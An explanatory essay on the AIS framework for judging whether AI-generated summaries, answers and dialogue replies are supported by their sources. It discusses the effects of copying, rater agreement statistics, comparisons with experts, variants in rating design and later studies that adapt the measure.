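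Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, also found that most systems scored higher than the references. Their raters accepted the CNN/DailyMail references as faithful 84% of the time, compared with 54.1% under AIS. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 study used a different sample and averaged the votes of three crowd workers. But the gap suggests that a low score can depend heavily on how strict the instructions are.

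They then hired freelance writers to write new summaries of some of the articles. Overall, raters judged these about as good as the summaries by the best language model in the study. The 54.1% therefore doesn't establish how well a competent human summariser would score, and a system that scores higher isn't necessarily better than a person.

#### Consequences for training and evaluation

Showing a model unfaithful reference summaries can make its own summaries less faithful. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues tested this with XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had used. Raters found only 37% of its reference summaries faithful. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions scored 97% when it received only an instruction to summarise, but 77% when the researchers first showed it five of the reference summaries as examples.

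Poor reference summaries can make automatic scores misleading. On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE scores, meaning more words in common with the references, tended to be slightly less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references were better, the correlation was 0.54. AIS avoids this problem because raters compare an output with its source, not with a reference.

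Models vary in how much they repeat the faults of their training data. In the AIS study, plain T5's replies were supported more than twice as often as the human replies it had learned from. Dziri and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which included unsupported material in 81.2% of its replies after training on the same dataset. The results for the controlled T5 show that a model can stay close to its source even when most of the replies it learns from are unsupported, as long as labels in the training data identify the supported ones.

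Another solution is to collect better data. In *FaithDial* (2022), one speaker plays a bot and must rely only on the knowledge available for that turn. A reply counts as faithful only if one or more pieces of that knowledge together logically imply it, so a reply about the speaker's own parents would not qualify.

### Copying and high scores

A sentence copied from a source will usually pass the "according to" test, so a system could score close to 100% by copying a clear sentence every time. Rashkin and colleagues expected copying to do well and don't treat it as a flaw in the measure.

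A system with high scores can still give replies that are of little use. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues present a conversation about Chanel's first perfume in which one person asks when the chemist made it. Plain T5 replied that he was making it in the 1920s. The controlled version copied its whole source sentence, which says Chanel felt the time was right for a scent that would "epitomize the flapper". The copy is fully supported, but it doesn't answer the question nearly as well.

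Dziri and colleagues measured how common this was in a version of GPT-2 that used the same kind of labels. Its rate of unsupported content was 36%, the lowest of the three models they tested on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its replies were uncooperative, and most of those copied much or all of the source. Only 19.5% of its replies were both supported and suited to the conversation, compared with 24.1% of the human replies. AIS raters ignore relevance, so they would have accepted many of the copied replies and ranked this model well above the humans.

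#### When copied text misleads

A summary copied entirely from its source can still fail the AIS standard. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 copy-only systems wrote of CNN/DailyMail articles. They found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

One article reports that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave their rubbish behind. It then says "That's why" a group from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect waste. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army but left out the rubbish, so its summary implies that the group is going because most climbers fail. The article doesn't support that explanation, even though every word of the summary comes from it.

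MatchSum, one of the 16 systems, scored 99.4% under AIS. Much of the difference from Zhang, Wan and Bansal's findings comes from using the conditional score, which leaves out summaries that raters rejected on the first screen. The most common problem that Zhang, Wan and Bansal found, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. Another 10.7% contained a sentence that depended on a missing one, for instance because it began with "but". AIS raters should catch such faults on the first screen, where they rejected 10% of MatchSum's summaries. Its joint score, which counts those rejections as failures, was 89.5%.

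Outright false connections, like the one about Everest, were rarer. A pronoun referred to the wrong thing in 3.9% of the summaries, and 1.1% contained a false link between sentences. Another 4.9% were misleading in other ways, such as through a biased selection of facts. All of these should fail the second screen, but only one of MatchSum's summaries did. MatchSum may have been better than the average of the 16 systems. AIS raters may also have been less careful once they had found each sentence in the article.

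#### Taking copying into account

Measuring copying separately can make comparisons fairer, because a summariser can become more faithful simply by copying more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares each system with a control that copies to the same extent. By this standard, several methods proposed for improving faithfulness brought no consistent improvement. The AIS study of news summaries has no such control, so BigBird may have scored lower because it makes more mistakes when it rewrites, or just because it rewrites more often.

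Later benchmarks have added a requirement that the output be useful. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the definition of faithfulness from Rashkin and colleagues but warn that a model can score well by giving short, evasive answers. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports that statement, so it would pass under AIS.

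Jacovi and colleagues instead count any response that doesn't adequately address the request as inaccurate, even if the source fully supports it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps this rule. This is also a joint score, but it combines support with usefulness rather than interpretability. It penalises evasive answers and irrelevant copying, such as the sentence about the flapper, but a response copied word for word can still pass if it answers the question.

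## How far raters agree with each other and with experts

AIS scores come from majority votes, so they mean little unless raters tend to reach the same verdicts. Rashkin and colleagues measured how often their raters agreed with each other and, on a small sample, compared the raters' verdicts with those of two of the researchers.

### Training, audits and speed

The nine raters in Hyderabad worked full-time for companies that supply staff to Google. They were native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics. They learned to rate conversations first, then moved on to summaries and tables.

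In pilot rounds of 50 to 100 items, raters had to justify every verdict in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common errors, gave the raters feedback and revised the instructions. They checked some of the later ratings for persistent errors. The raters also collected cases they couldn't decide. The researchers decided these and added the recurring problems to the instructions. High agreement after this training shows that people can learn the rating conventions, but untrained readers might reach different verdicts.

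A project lead on the raters' team also checked samples of finished judgements and approved 99% of those on conversations, 98% on summaries and 96% on tables. The lead approved only 67% of the sample from the first batch of summaries, but that sample contained about five judgements. Rashkin and colleagues consider the 96% the most representative figure, because the lead checked about a quarter of the table judgements and less than a tenth of the others.

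These figures don't measure accuracy against an independent answer. Someone from the same team could easily share the raters' misreadings, and people who review an existing verdict may lean towards it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) asked people to grade how well cited passages supported AI-written sentences. People who first saw the grade given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched it 72% of the time, while those who graded without seeing it matched it 56% of the time. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap.

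The AIS raters became much faster over the course of the study:

| Stage | Written justification | Conversations | Summaries | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Required | 375 seconds | 687 seconds | 325 seconds |
| Start of main ratings | Not required | 137 seconds | 308 seconds | 238 seconds |
| End of main ratings | Not required | 73 seconds | 264 seconds | 194 seconds |

The largest drop in time per item came when raters no longer had to write justifications, so it is unclear how much practice contributed to it. After that, the time fell by 46% for conversations but only 14% for summaries. Raters had far more practice with conversations, and Rashkin and colleagues think summaries might have become faster with more of it. But raters would still have had to read a whole news article for each summary. At the final speeds, five raters would need about 73 hours in total to judge 200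 summaries from one system, and about 20 hours for 200 conversational replies.

### Three measures of agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Five raters form ten pairs. If they split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree. If they split three to two, the most divided they can be, four pairs agree, so the lowest possible pairwise agreement for five raters is 40%.

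The F1 score compares each rater with the majority. For "yes" answers, it is the harmonic mean of the share of the rater's "yes" answers that the majority also gave and the share of the majority's "yes" answers that the rater also gave, so it is low if either share is low. Rashkin and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated F1 for "yes" answers, for "no" answers, or as an average of the two. F1 slightly overstates agreement because each rater's own vote is part of the majority. If five people answered by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time.

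Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs that differ. Expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the study's answers differ. If a share p of all answers is "yes", expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), apart from a small correction for sample size.

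In Wizard of Wikipedia, 93% of pairs agreed on whether replies were understandable, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.60. These two figures are consistent with about 90% of the answers being "yes". Raters who said "yes" that often while ignoring the replies would disagree about 17.5% of the time. The real raters disagreed 7% of the time, which is 60% less and gives an alpha of 0.60.

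The same 93% agreement can produce very different alphas, depending on how evenly the answers are divided:

| Share of "yes" answers | Expected disagreement | Alpha at 93% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 96% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Low alphas like these are common when one answer is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers four sets of ratings in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each set, raters agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45.

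### Agreement in the four studies

These are the agreement figures for both AIS questions:

| Dataset | Question | F1 against majority | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Interpretable | 0.83 | 80% | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Supported | 0.92 | 89% | 0.69 |
| QReCC | Interpretable | 0.97 | 96% | 0.91 |
| QReCC | Supported | 0.93 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Interpretable | 0.88 | 93% | 0.60 |
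| Wizard of Wikipedia | Supported | 0.95 | 88% | 0.79 |
| ToTTo | Interpretable | 0.95 | 95% | 0.84 |
| ToTTo | Supported | 0.92 | 92% | 0.74 |

Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. All four alphas for support are in the tentative range.

The alphas for interpretability vary much more, from 0.46 to 0.91, but some of that variation comes from the systems rather than the raters. Raw agreement was almost as high for Wizard of Wikipedia as for QReCC. QReCC has a much higher alpha because several of its systems often wrote unclear answers, so raters had many chances to say "no". The alpha of 0.46 for news summaries is a more serious problem, because one pair of raters in five disagreed about whether a summary was understandable.

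Rashkin and colleagues suggest that alpha is generally lowest for summaries because the texts are longer. This explanation fits the interpretability figures better than the support figures. On support, raters agreed on 89% of pairs for both summaries and QReCC answers, and alpha was lower for summaries because the ratings were less evenly mixed.

The table's agreement and alpha figures for support in Wizard of Wikipedia don't quite fit the formula. With two possible answers, expected disagreement can hardly exceed 0.50, so 88% agreement should give an alpha of at most about 0.76, but the table reports 0.79. The two calculations may have weighted items differently when some raters had flagged them or found them unclear.

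### How much a panel of five can settle

Alpha describes the reliability of single ratings, but the published scores use majorities of up to five. If raters make independent errors, combining their ratings makes the result much more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, estimates the reliability of the average of k ratings as k × alpha ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × alpha). For an alpha of 0.69, the lowest of the four on support, the estimated reliability of the average of five ratings is about 0.92.

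This is an average over all items, and some items are much less certain than others. If 40% of a large pool of raters would accept a claim, a majority of an independent panel of five would still accept it about 32% of the time (23.0% with three "yes" votes, 7.7% with four and 1.0% with five). A majority of a panel of three would accept it about 35% of the time.

| Share of the pool that would say "yes" | One rater says "yes" | Majority of three says "yes" | Majority of five says "yes" |
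|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

Adding raters to a majority vote corrects occasional mistakes but helps little when raters are divided over a claim. If one rater in ten would accept a claim by mistake, a panel of five almost never will. If 40% of raters would accept it, the panel would need about 65 people to bring the chance of a "yes" down to 5%.

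Five raters have a clearer advantage over three in showing that a claim is contested. When 40% of the pool of raters would say "yes", a panel of three is unanimous 28% of the time, compared with 9% for a panel of five. So a researcher who treats unanimous verdicts as the clear cases, as Rashkin and colleagues suggest, will mistake fewer contested claims for clear ones with five raters.

Contested claims affect a system's overall score less than the verdict on a single output. If 20 of 200 outputs were divided this way, a panel of five would accept about six of them, give or take two, so the score would vary by about one percentage point from panel to panel. This variation is a bigger problem for anyone who treats each majority vote as the correct answer for that output.

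The calculation also assumes that raters vote independently, but the nine raters had the same training and worked in one team. If they rated everything again, fewer verdicts would probably change than the calculation suggests.

### Comparison with two experts

Two of the researchers rated 50 news summaries and 50 QReCC answers as experts. They used the same interface as the raters and worked separately at first, then discussed their verdicts until they agreed. They could mark an ambiguous item as "either option acceptable". Rashkin and colleagues note that these experts didn't have more practice at the task than the raters. Their advantages were their general education, their knowledge of the framework, and the chance to discuss each item at their own pace.

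The table compares individual raters with the experts' consensus. The figures for raters among themselves are from the full datasets.

| Dataset | Question | Raters with each other | Raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Interpretable | 80%, alpha 0.46 | 60%, alpha −0.04 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Supported | 89%, alpha 0.69 | 86%, alpha 0.61 |
| QReCC | Interpretable | 96%, alpha 0.91 | 81%, alpha 0.54 |
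| QReCC | Supported | 89%, alpha 0.76 | 78%, alpha 0.54 |

Raters agreed with each other more than with the experts on every question. On the question of support, the difference was small for summaries and larger for QReCC answers. All of these figures are rough because each task had only 50 items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that even with 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically if one answer is rare.

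Raters and experts agreed no better than chance on whether summaries were interpretable. They gave the same answer 60% of the time. Their alpha was −0.04, which implies that random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 62% of the time.

Several summaries that raters accepted and experts rejected leave out something essential. In one, the broadcaster Charlie Stayt omits the letter "c" when he writes "the word" on a whiteboard at a primary school, but the summary doesn't say which word. In another, an expert promises that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, but the summary doesn't say what they would taste. A third begins "in fact, it's an advert", although nothing comes before it.

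Raters probably let all three pass because a casual reader gets the gist. But the instructions tell raters to answer "no" if any part of an output is unclear, so the experts seem to have followed them more faithfully. Rashkin and colleagues excuse the raters' leniency because they use this question only to filter outputs before the question about support. That is reasonable for the conditional score, but lenient answers here can directly raise the joint score.

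#### Mayer and Adams

Raters were also more lenient than experts about support. For QReCC answers, most disagreements were about whether the source and the reply referred to the same person or thing. For example, raters accepted the replies about John Mayer's charity and John Adams's legal studies, but the experts didn't.

In the Mayer case, the raters' verdict seems at least as good. It would be strange if a different Mayer had founded a charity that auctions John Mayer's guitar picks. The passage also lists Jennifer Aniston and Katy Perry among his former partners, so anyone who follows celebrity news would know which Mayer it is about. A strict reader could object that recognizing him from those names relies on knowledge from outside the source, but the detail about the guitar picks doesn't.

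The Adams passage requires slightly more inference. Its portrait captions name both John Adams and Abigail Smith Adams, and according to the text, "adams" began reading law in 1756. The next sentence uses "he" for this person, which rules out Abigail. The experts could still argue that a caption doesn't establish whom the main text is about.

In both cases, the lenient raters used clues in the passage to identify someone. That differs from overlooking an error, as raters did when they accepted the summary that said Gary Johnson's players, not Johnson himself, wrote out the promise. Both appear as leniency in the statistics, but only overlooking an error is clearly a mistake.

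### Whose judgement should count

The two experts helped write the definition, so comparing raters with them is a natural way to check whether raters apply it as its designers intended. But a high score would show only that raters had learned to read as these two people do. The definition refers to a generic hearer, and two specialists who have discussed every item do not obviously represent one better than five careful readers without special training in linguistics.

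Raters may be a better guide than experts to whether users could verify a system's replies, provided the raters know roughly what the users know. For ranking systems, Rashkin and colleagues argue that consistency between raters matters most. If raters are equally lenient towards every system, the ranking stays the same. But leniency about vague wording may help systems that write vaguely more than it helps others.

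Experts can also be inaccurate. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers included hidden test claims whose correct labels they already knew. Four in five of these contained a planted error, so someone who rejected everything should have scored about 80%. The specialists scored 60.8%, so they must have accepted many of the planted errors, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

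The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from a series of increasingly capable AI systems, and decided each time whether to change the existing label. After four rounds, the labels were correct for 90.9% of the hidden claims. Some of the improvement must come from the AI systems' evidence, and the task is harder than an AIS rating because it involves searching the scientific literature. Still, the same people did much better when they could compare two arguments than when they reached a verdict alone. The AIS experts had a similar advantage over the raters because they could discuss each item before settling on an answer.

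Rechecking disputed cases can also show whether raters disagree because they apply different standards or because one of them made a mistake. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 sentences on which the first human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the sentences the first judges had rated from scratch, the new judge agreed with them only 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. All of these cases were disputed, so 31% is not a general rate of agreement between people, but it does show that a trained judge's verdict isn't a safe way to settle a dispute.

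Some of the first judges' verdicts were plainly wrong. For example, one judge chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages. Thakur and colleagues attribute such errors to careless reading. They suspect that judges who found support where there was none sometimes relied on memory instead of the passage. The AIS raters may have made both kinds of mistake, but they stopped writing justifications after the pilot, so the reasons for their later verdicts weren't recorded.

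### Agreement in later studies

The closest comparison is with the attribution ratings in *SEAHORSE*, which use the AIS definition. Two smaller studies also measured how well people agreed about support, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does but compares two raters at a time. In *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to questions about images, graduate students judged whether cited sources supported the answers. In *ragR* (2026), a paper presenting software for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, two people judged individual statements.

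| Study | Unit that raters judge | Ratings per item | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, news | Whole summary | 5 | 89% | Alpha 0.69 |
| Rashkin and colleagues, QReCC | Whole answer | 5 | 89% | Alpha 0.76 |
| *SEAHORSE* | Whole summary | 1 for most, 3 for some | 73% | Alpha 0.47 |
| *MAVIS* | Whole answer | 2 | Not given | Kappa 0.59 |
| *ragR* | Single statement | 2 | At least 95% | Kappa 0.60 to 0.88, with one value of 0 |

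Lack of training does not explain the lower agreement in *SEAHORSE*. Its raters were also full-time staff, and they had to rate 20 to 30 summaries from a set of 109 with known correct ratings before starting. Those who did poorly got feedback and rated another 10 to 20 summaries, repeating this as needed. The researchers later removed a few raters whose work had problems.

Raters disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs when judging whether summaries were fully supported, and their alpha was 0.47. This alpha reflects real disagreement rather than an uneven mix of answers. Depending on the system, raters found between 27% and 71% of the summaries fully supported, so the two answers were fairly balanced overall. The same raters agreed 93% of the time on whether summaries were comprehensible, but their alpha was still only 0.49, mainly because nearly all the answers were "yes".

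The mix of languages may also lower agreement, but the kind of summary probably matters more. Even on English summaries, raters agreed only 69% of the time, less than on German, Spanish, Russian or Turkish ones. Two of the three systems in the AIS news study copied much of their text, and a rater can verify a copied sentence by finding it in the article. The *SEAHORSE* systems mostly rewrote their sources, so raters had more room to disagree about whether a paraphrase went too far. Raters could also answer "unsure", which gave them one more way to differ.

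Most *SEAHORSE* summaries have only one rating, so other raters can't outvote a mistaken one. If 40% of the rater pool would accept a claim, it has the full 40% chance of getting a "yes".

In *ragR*, the task was easier because each statement was short and the sources supported nearly all of them. The kappa of 0 comes from a set of 30 statements in which one person marked every statement as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 29 out of 30, but kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when both people say "yes" that often, chance alone also predicts 29. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates. It ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 across the study's yes-or-no ratings.

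## What changes when the question, the scale or the unit changes

All the AIS scores and agreement figures so far come from one design, with two yes-or-no questions about a whole output. For the journal version, Rashkin and colleagues tested whether other designs would have led to different results. They took 200 news summaries, including the 50 that the two experts had rated, and recruited new raters with no training in the task. One group used the original design as a control, so that a change of raters wouldn't look like an effect of the design. Three other groups each used a different version:

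- Without the interpretability question, raters judged only whether the article supported the summary.
- On a five-point scale, raters graded support as "fully", "mostly", "somewhat", "mostly not" or "not at all" attributable. They still answered the interpretability question first.
- Sentence by sentence, raters saw the whole summary and then answered both yes-or-no questions about each of its sentences.

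### Time and raters' impressions

After finishing, the raters scored the difficulty of the task, their understanding of the instructions and their confidence in their answers, each out of five.

| Design | Mean time | Median time | Difficulty | Understood instructions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 204 seconds | 177 seconds | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| No interpretability question | 210 seconds | 200 seconds | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
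| Five-point scale | 223 seconds | 186 seconds | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Sentence by sentence | 258 seconds | 248 seconds | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Each group had only five to ten people, so the survey gives impressions and not reliable differences.

Removing the interpretability question saved no time. In the original design, raters who find a summary unclear don't have to read the article, which may offset the time the extra question takes. A few raters who worked without the question said they spent longer on summaries with incoherent grammar, unknown words or too little context, where they had to decide whether the article supported a claim they couldn't identify.

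Raters found the five-point scale easiest, although it took slightly longer than the original design. The median rating time rose by only nine seconds, but some ratings took much longer and raised the mean. Raters spent the most time on summaries they graded as "somewhat" or "mostly not" attributable.

Rating a summary sentence by sentence took 54 seconds longer than rating it as a whole, an increase of 27%. But it produces more verdicts, and raters read the article only once. For a three-sentence summary, each verdict takes about 86 seconds, compared with 204 for a single verdict on the whole summary. Rashkin and colleagues consider this method feasible for researchers who want more detail and have the time. Raters liked it least and found it hardest to judge whether individual sentences were interpretable.

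In every group, raters said that reading the article took the longest. They could quickly find a sentence that a summary had copied, but had to read the whole article to confirm that a claim was missing. Changing the question or the scale doesn't avoid this work. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that highlighting important words in the source might help.

In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) had 12 people check machine-written answers against a text. Without highlights, they took an average of 172 seconds per answer and were right 84.1% of the time. When a model trained to find the supporting sentences highlighted them, they took 149 seconds and were right 86.4% of the time. With highlights from the same model without that training, they took 163 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 77.3%. The sample is small, but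 the results suggest that bad highlights can make people less accurate than having no highlights.

### Agreement with the experts

Rashkin and colleagues compared the quality of the verdicts by counting how often each group's majority matched the experts on the 50 summaries. Under the original design, the majority matched the experts on 27.

| Variant | Both designs match the experts | Only the original matches | Only the variant matches | Neither matches | Variant's total | p-value |
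|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability question | 21 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 26 | 1.00 |
| Five-point scale, 4 or 5 counts as "yes" | 23 | 4 | 4 | 19 | 27 | 0.72 |
| Five-point scale, only 5 counts as "yes" | 24 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 31 | 0.34 |
| Sentence by sentence | 24 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 29 | 0.73 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the summaries where only one of the two designs matched the experts. If the designs were equally good, these summaries should split about evenly between them. None of the splits was uneven enough to be statistically significant, and Rashkin and colleagues conclude that removing the interpretability question may not have much impact.

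However, the test could have detected only large differences. Each comparison had between 8 and 11 informative summaries. To reach p < 0.05, one design would have had to do better on at least nine out of ten, or on all eight if there were only eight. A variant would therefore have needed to match the experts on at least eight more or eight fewer summaries than the original, a difference of 16 percentage points.

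The five-point scale with the strict cut-off did best, with four more matches than the original, an advantage of 8 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for this difference runs from 4 points worse to 20 points better. If the true advantage were 8 points, researchers would need about 230 expert-rated summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This sample was therefore too small to show whether one design is better or they are equally good.

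Even these calculations may be too optimistic, because the test treats the summaries as independent. Each group had at most ten raters, so one unusually lenient person could have affected many verdicts. Rashkin and colleagues also didn't run the original design with two new groups, which would have shown how many verdicts change just because the raters are different. It might be normal for 8 to 11 verdicts out of 50 to change.

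#### Why so few verdicts matched

The number of matches is low under every design. In the original design, the untrained raters agreed with the experts on 27 of 50 summaries (54%). The interpretability question may be part of the reason, since even the trained raters had agreed with the experts on it no better than chance. Rashkin and colleagues don't specify whether a summary that the experts found unclear counts as a "no" in this comparison. If it does, raters who let vague summaries pass would get many of them wrong.

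Most of these mismatches also had little to do with the format of the task. The original design failed to match the experts on 23 summaries, and each variant also failed on 16 to 19 of those. The untrained raters seem to have applied a different standard from the experts.

The strict cut-off may have helped because the experts were stricter. A rater who notices a small error might still answer "yes" when the only alternative is "no", but choose "mostly" on a five-point scale. The strict cut-off counts "mostly" as "no", as the AIS definition requires, while the relaxed one counts it as "yes". The same ratings matched the experts' judgements on 31 summaries with the strict cut-off and 27 with the relaxed one. Anyone who uses a scale therefore has to report the cut-off, and should choose it before seeing which one gives the better result.

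#### The ranking of systems

All the designs ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, which matters most to researchers who only want to know which system is best. Rashkin and colleagues conclude that any of the designs would have led to the same findings about these outputs, but they don't report the scores behind the rankings, only that the margins differed. The systems ranged from one that copies sentences to one that writes new ones, so the order was easy to find. It is less clear whether the designs would agree on systems that are close in quality.

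#### What the study didn't test

Removing the interpretability question doesn't test whether raters judge interpretability more strictly when the source is hidden, because no group answered that question with the source visible.

The study also didn't test partial credit. Raters in the sentence-by-sentence group gave separate verdicts, but Rashkin and colleagues still counted a summary as attributable only if every sentence was both interpretable and supported. Later studies often replaced this all-or-nothing rule with an average.

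### One unsupported sentence in five

Suppose a system gives a five-sentence answer and its source fully supports four of the sentences. Under the original rule, the answer isn't attributable and scores 0%. If the score is averaged over sentences, the answer gets 80%.

The average comes from Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, who call it a sentence-level extension of AIS. Annotators give each sentence s in a text y a score of 1 if the evidence A fully supports it and 0 if not. The score of the text is the mean of these:

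score(y, A) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ AIS(s, A), where n is the number of sentences

Annotators also see the surrounding sentences and any question the text answers, so they can still work out what "he" or "it" means.

Gao and colleagues had a good reason to give partial credit. RARR is a system that searches for evidence after a language model has written a text, then edits the text to fit that evidence. If two of five sentences are unsupported and RARR corrects one, the average rises from 60% to 80%, while the original score would stay at 0 despite the improvement.

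But the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed, and it can change which system is ahead. Suppose three systems each give ten answers of five sentences:

| System | Errors | Score by whole answer | Score by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two answers are entirely unsupported and eight are faultless | 80% | 80% |
| B | Every answer has one unsupported sentence | 0% | 80% |
| C | Five answers have one unsupported sentence each | 50% | 90% |

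Systems A and B have the same score when rated by sentence, but a user of B never gets a fully supported answer. System C scores higher than A by sentence but lower by whole answer. The unchanged ranking in the study of news summaries doesn't rule out such a reversal, because all of the study's designs used the all-or-nothing rule.

A system can also raise its average by writing more. If it adds five safe, well-supported sentences to the answer with one error, the score rises from 80% to 90%, although the error is still there. Under the original rule, extra sentences can never help an answer pass and may make it fail.

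Researchers also have to decide how to combine answers of different lengths. *RARR* averages the sentence scores within each text, while *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs* (2024), a study of conversations about meeting transcripts, pools the sentences from all the answers, which gives long answers more weight. Suppose one answer has a single, supported sentence and another has nine sentences, six of them supported. The average of the two answers' scores is 83%, but only 70% of the pooled sentences are supported.

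An even smaller unit gives a higher score for the same answer. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split sentences into single facts and got an average of 2.6 facts per sentence. At that rate, the five-sentence answer contains 13 facts. If one of them is unsupported, the answer scores 92% by fact, 80% by sentence and 0% as a whole.

Hirsch and colleagues use single facts as the unit because readers often want to check only one detail. In a dataset where people had marked the supporting passages, a reader needed an average of 128 characters of source text to verify one fact and 231 to verify a whole sentence. Smaller units are therefore more useful for some purposes, but their scores aren't comparable with scores for whole answers.

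### Later studies that use AIS

Researchers have kept the name AIS for procedures that differ in much more than the unit. Hirsch and colleagues use it for checking single facts. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* that they follow the AIS process when they check whether pieces of evidence are useful. Radevski and colleagues build on the idea of attribution to test how well models find the sentences in a text that support a given answer, but they don't report an AIS score.

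| Study | Interpretability question | Unit | Who decides | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Yes | Whole output | Majority of five trained raters | Share of interpretable outputs that are fully supported |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Yes | Short answer with its question | Majority of five trained raters | Share of answers that pass both questions |
| Muller and colleagues | Yes | Short answer with one passage | At least two of three raters | Share of answers with a supporting passage |
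| Hirsch and colleagues | No | Single fact | The researchers | Share of facts that are supported |
| Yan and colleagues | No | Piece of evidence | Three annotators | Correlation with automatic scores |
| Radevski and colleagues | No | Sentence in the source | Labels in existing datasets | Accuracy in finding the supporting sentences |

#### The interpretability question

Muller and colleagues kept both questions. An answer needs votes from two of its three raters, and a rater who finds it unclear never reaches the second question, so an answer that two raters find unclear fails. Their score is closer to the joint score than to the conditional score in the original tables.

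In Hirsch and colleagues' study, a language model helps with the first question by rewriting each fact so that it makes sense on its own. In one example, the output includes "They deserve to know what they are eating", and the rewritten fact has to specify that "they" are consumers. This gives the rater something close to an explicature. But if the output never made clear who "they" were, the model would have to guess, and the rater would judge the guess. Under the original procedure, that output would fail at the first question.

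#### Changing the direction of the question

AIS tests whether the source supports everything in the output. Yan and colleagues instead test whether each piece of evidence supports a sentence in the answer, and treat it as noise if it doesn't. This helps detect irrelevant citations, which AIS doesn't penalise. A system could cite one passage that supports the whole output alongside nine irrelevant ones and still pass AIS.

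The two directions can give opposite results for the same answer. Yan and colleagues mention a sentence that calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because it is close to heavily populated areas. They note that its two facts need evidence from different sources. Two passages could together fully support the sentence, so it would pass under AIS. But under the rule for their human check, evidence is valid only if it supports a whole sentence. Neither passage does so alone, so the rule, taken literally, would make both passages noise.

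*Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs* avoids this problem by using two scores. One is the share of sentences that the cited passages together fully support. The other is the share of passages that support at least one piece of information in the answer, so both Mount Rainier passages would count. The paper rates 100 queries from each test set, after removing the responses that needed no source, about 20% of the total. Removing them also deals with friendly remarks, which AIS raters would have had to mark as unsupported.

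Radevski and colleagues go further from the original question, because they start with answers that a text is known to support and have a model find the supporting sentences. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several places, 87.6% of the sentences that the language model Llama 70B chose were correct, but it found only 37.5% of those it should have. An AIS rater who saw only its selection would often have had to reject a well-supported answer because some of the evidence was missing.

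#### Raters and languages

The cross-lingual study has by far the largest panel of these later adaptations. Muller and colleagues collected about 10,000 rated examples in their five languages, using answers from CORA, a system that searches Wikipedia in many languages. Some raters worked in the user's language, and software translated any passages in other languages for them. Others worked in English, and the software translated the question and answer for them as well.

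Across the five users' languages, the share of ratings that agreed with the majority ranged from 86.0% for Japanese to 91.9% for Bengali. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 89% for QReCC answers in the original study, which is the share of pairs of raters who agreed. When three raters split two to one, 67% of ratings agree with the majority, but only one pair in three agrees. If every item had three ratings, the share of pairs that agreed would range from about 72% for Japanese to 84% for Bengali.

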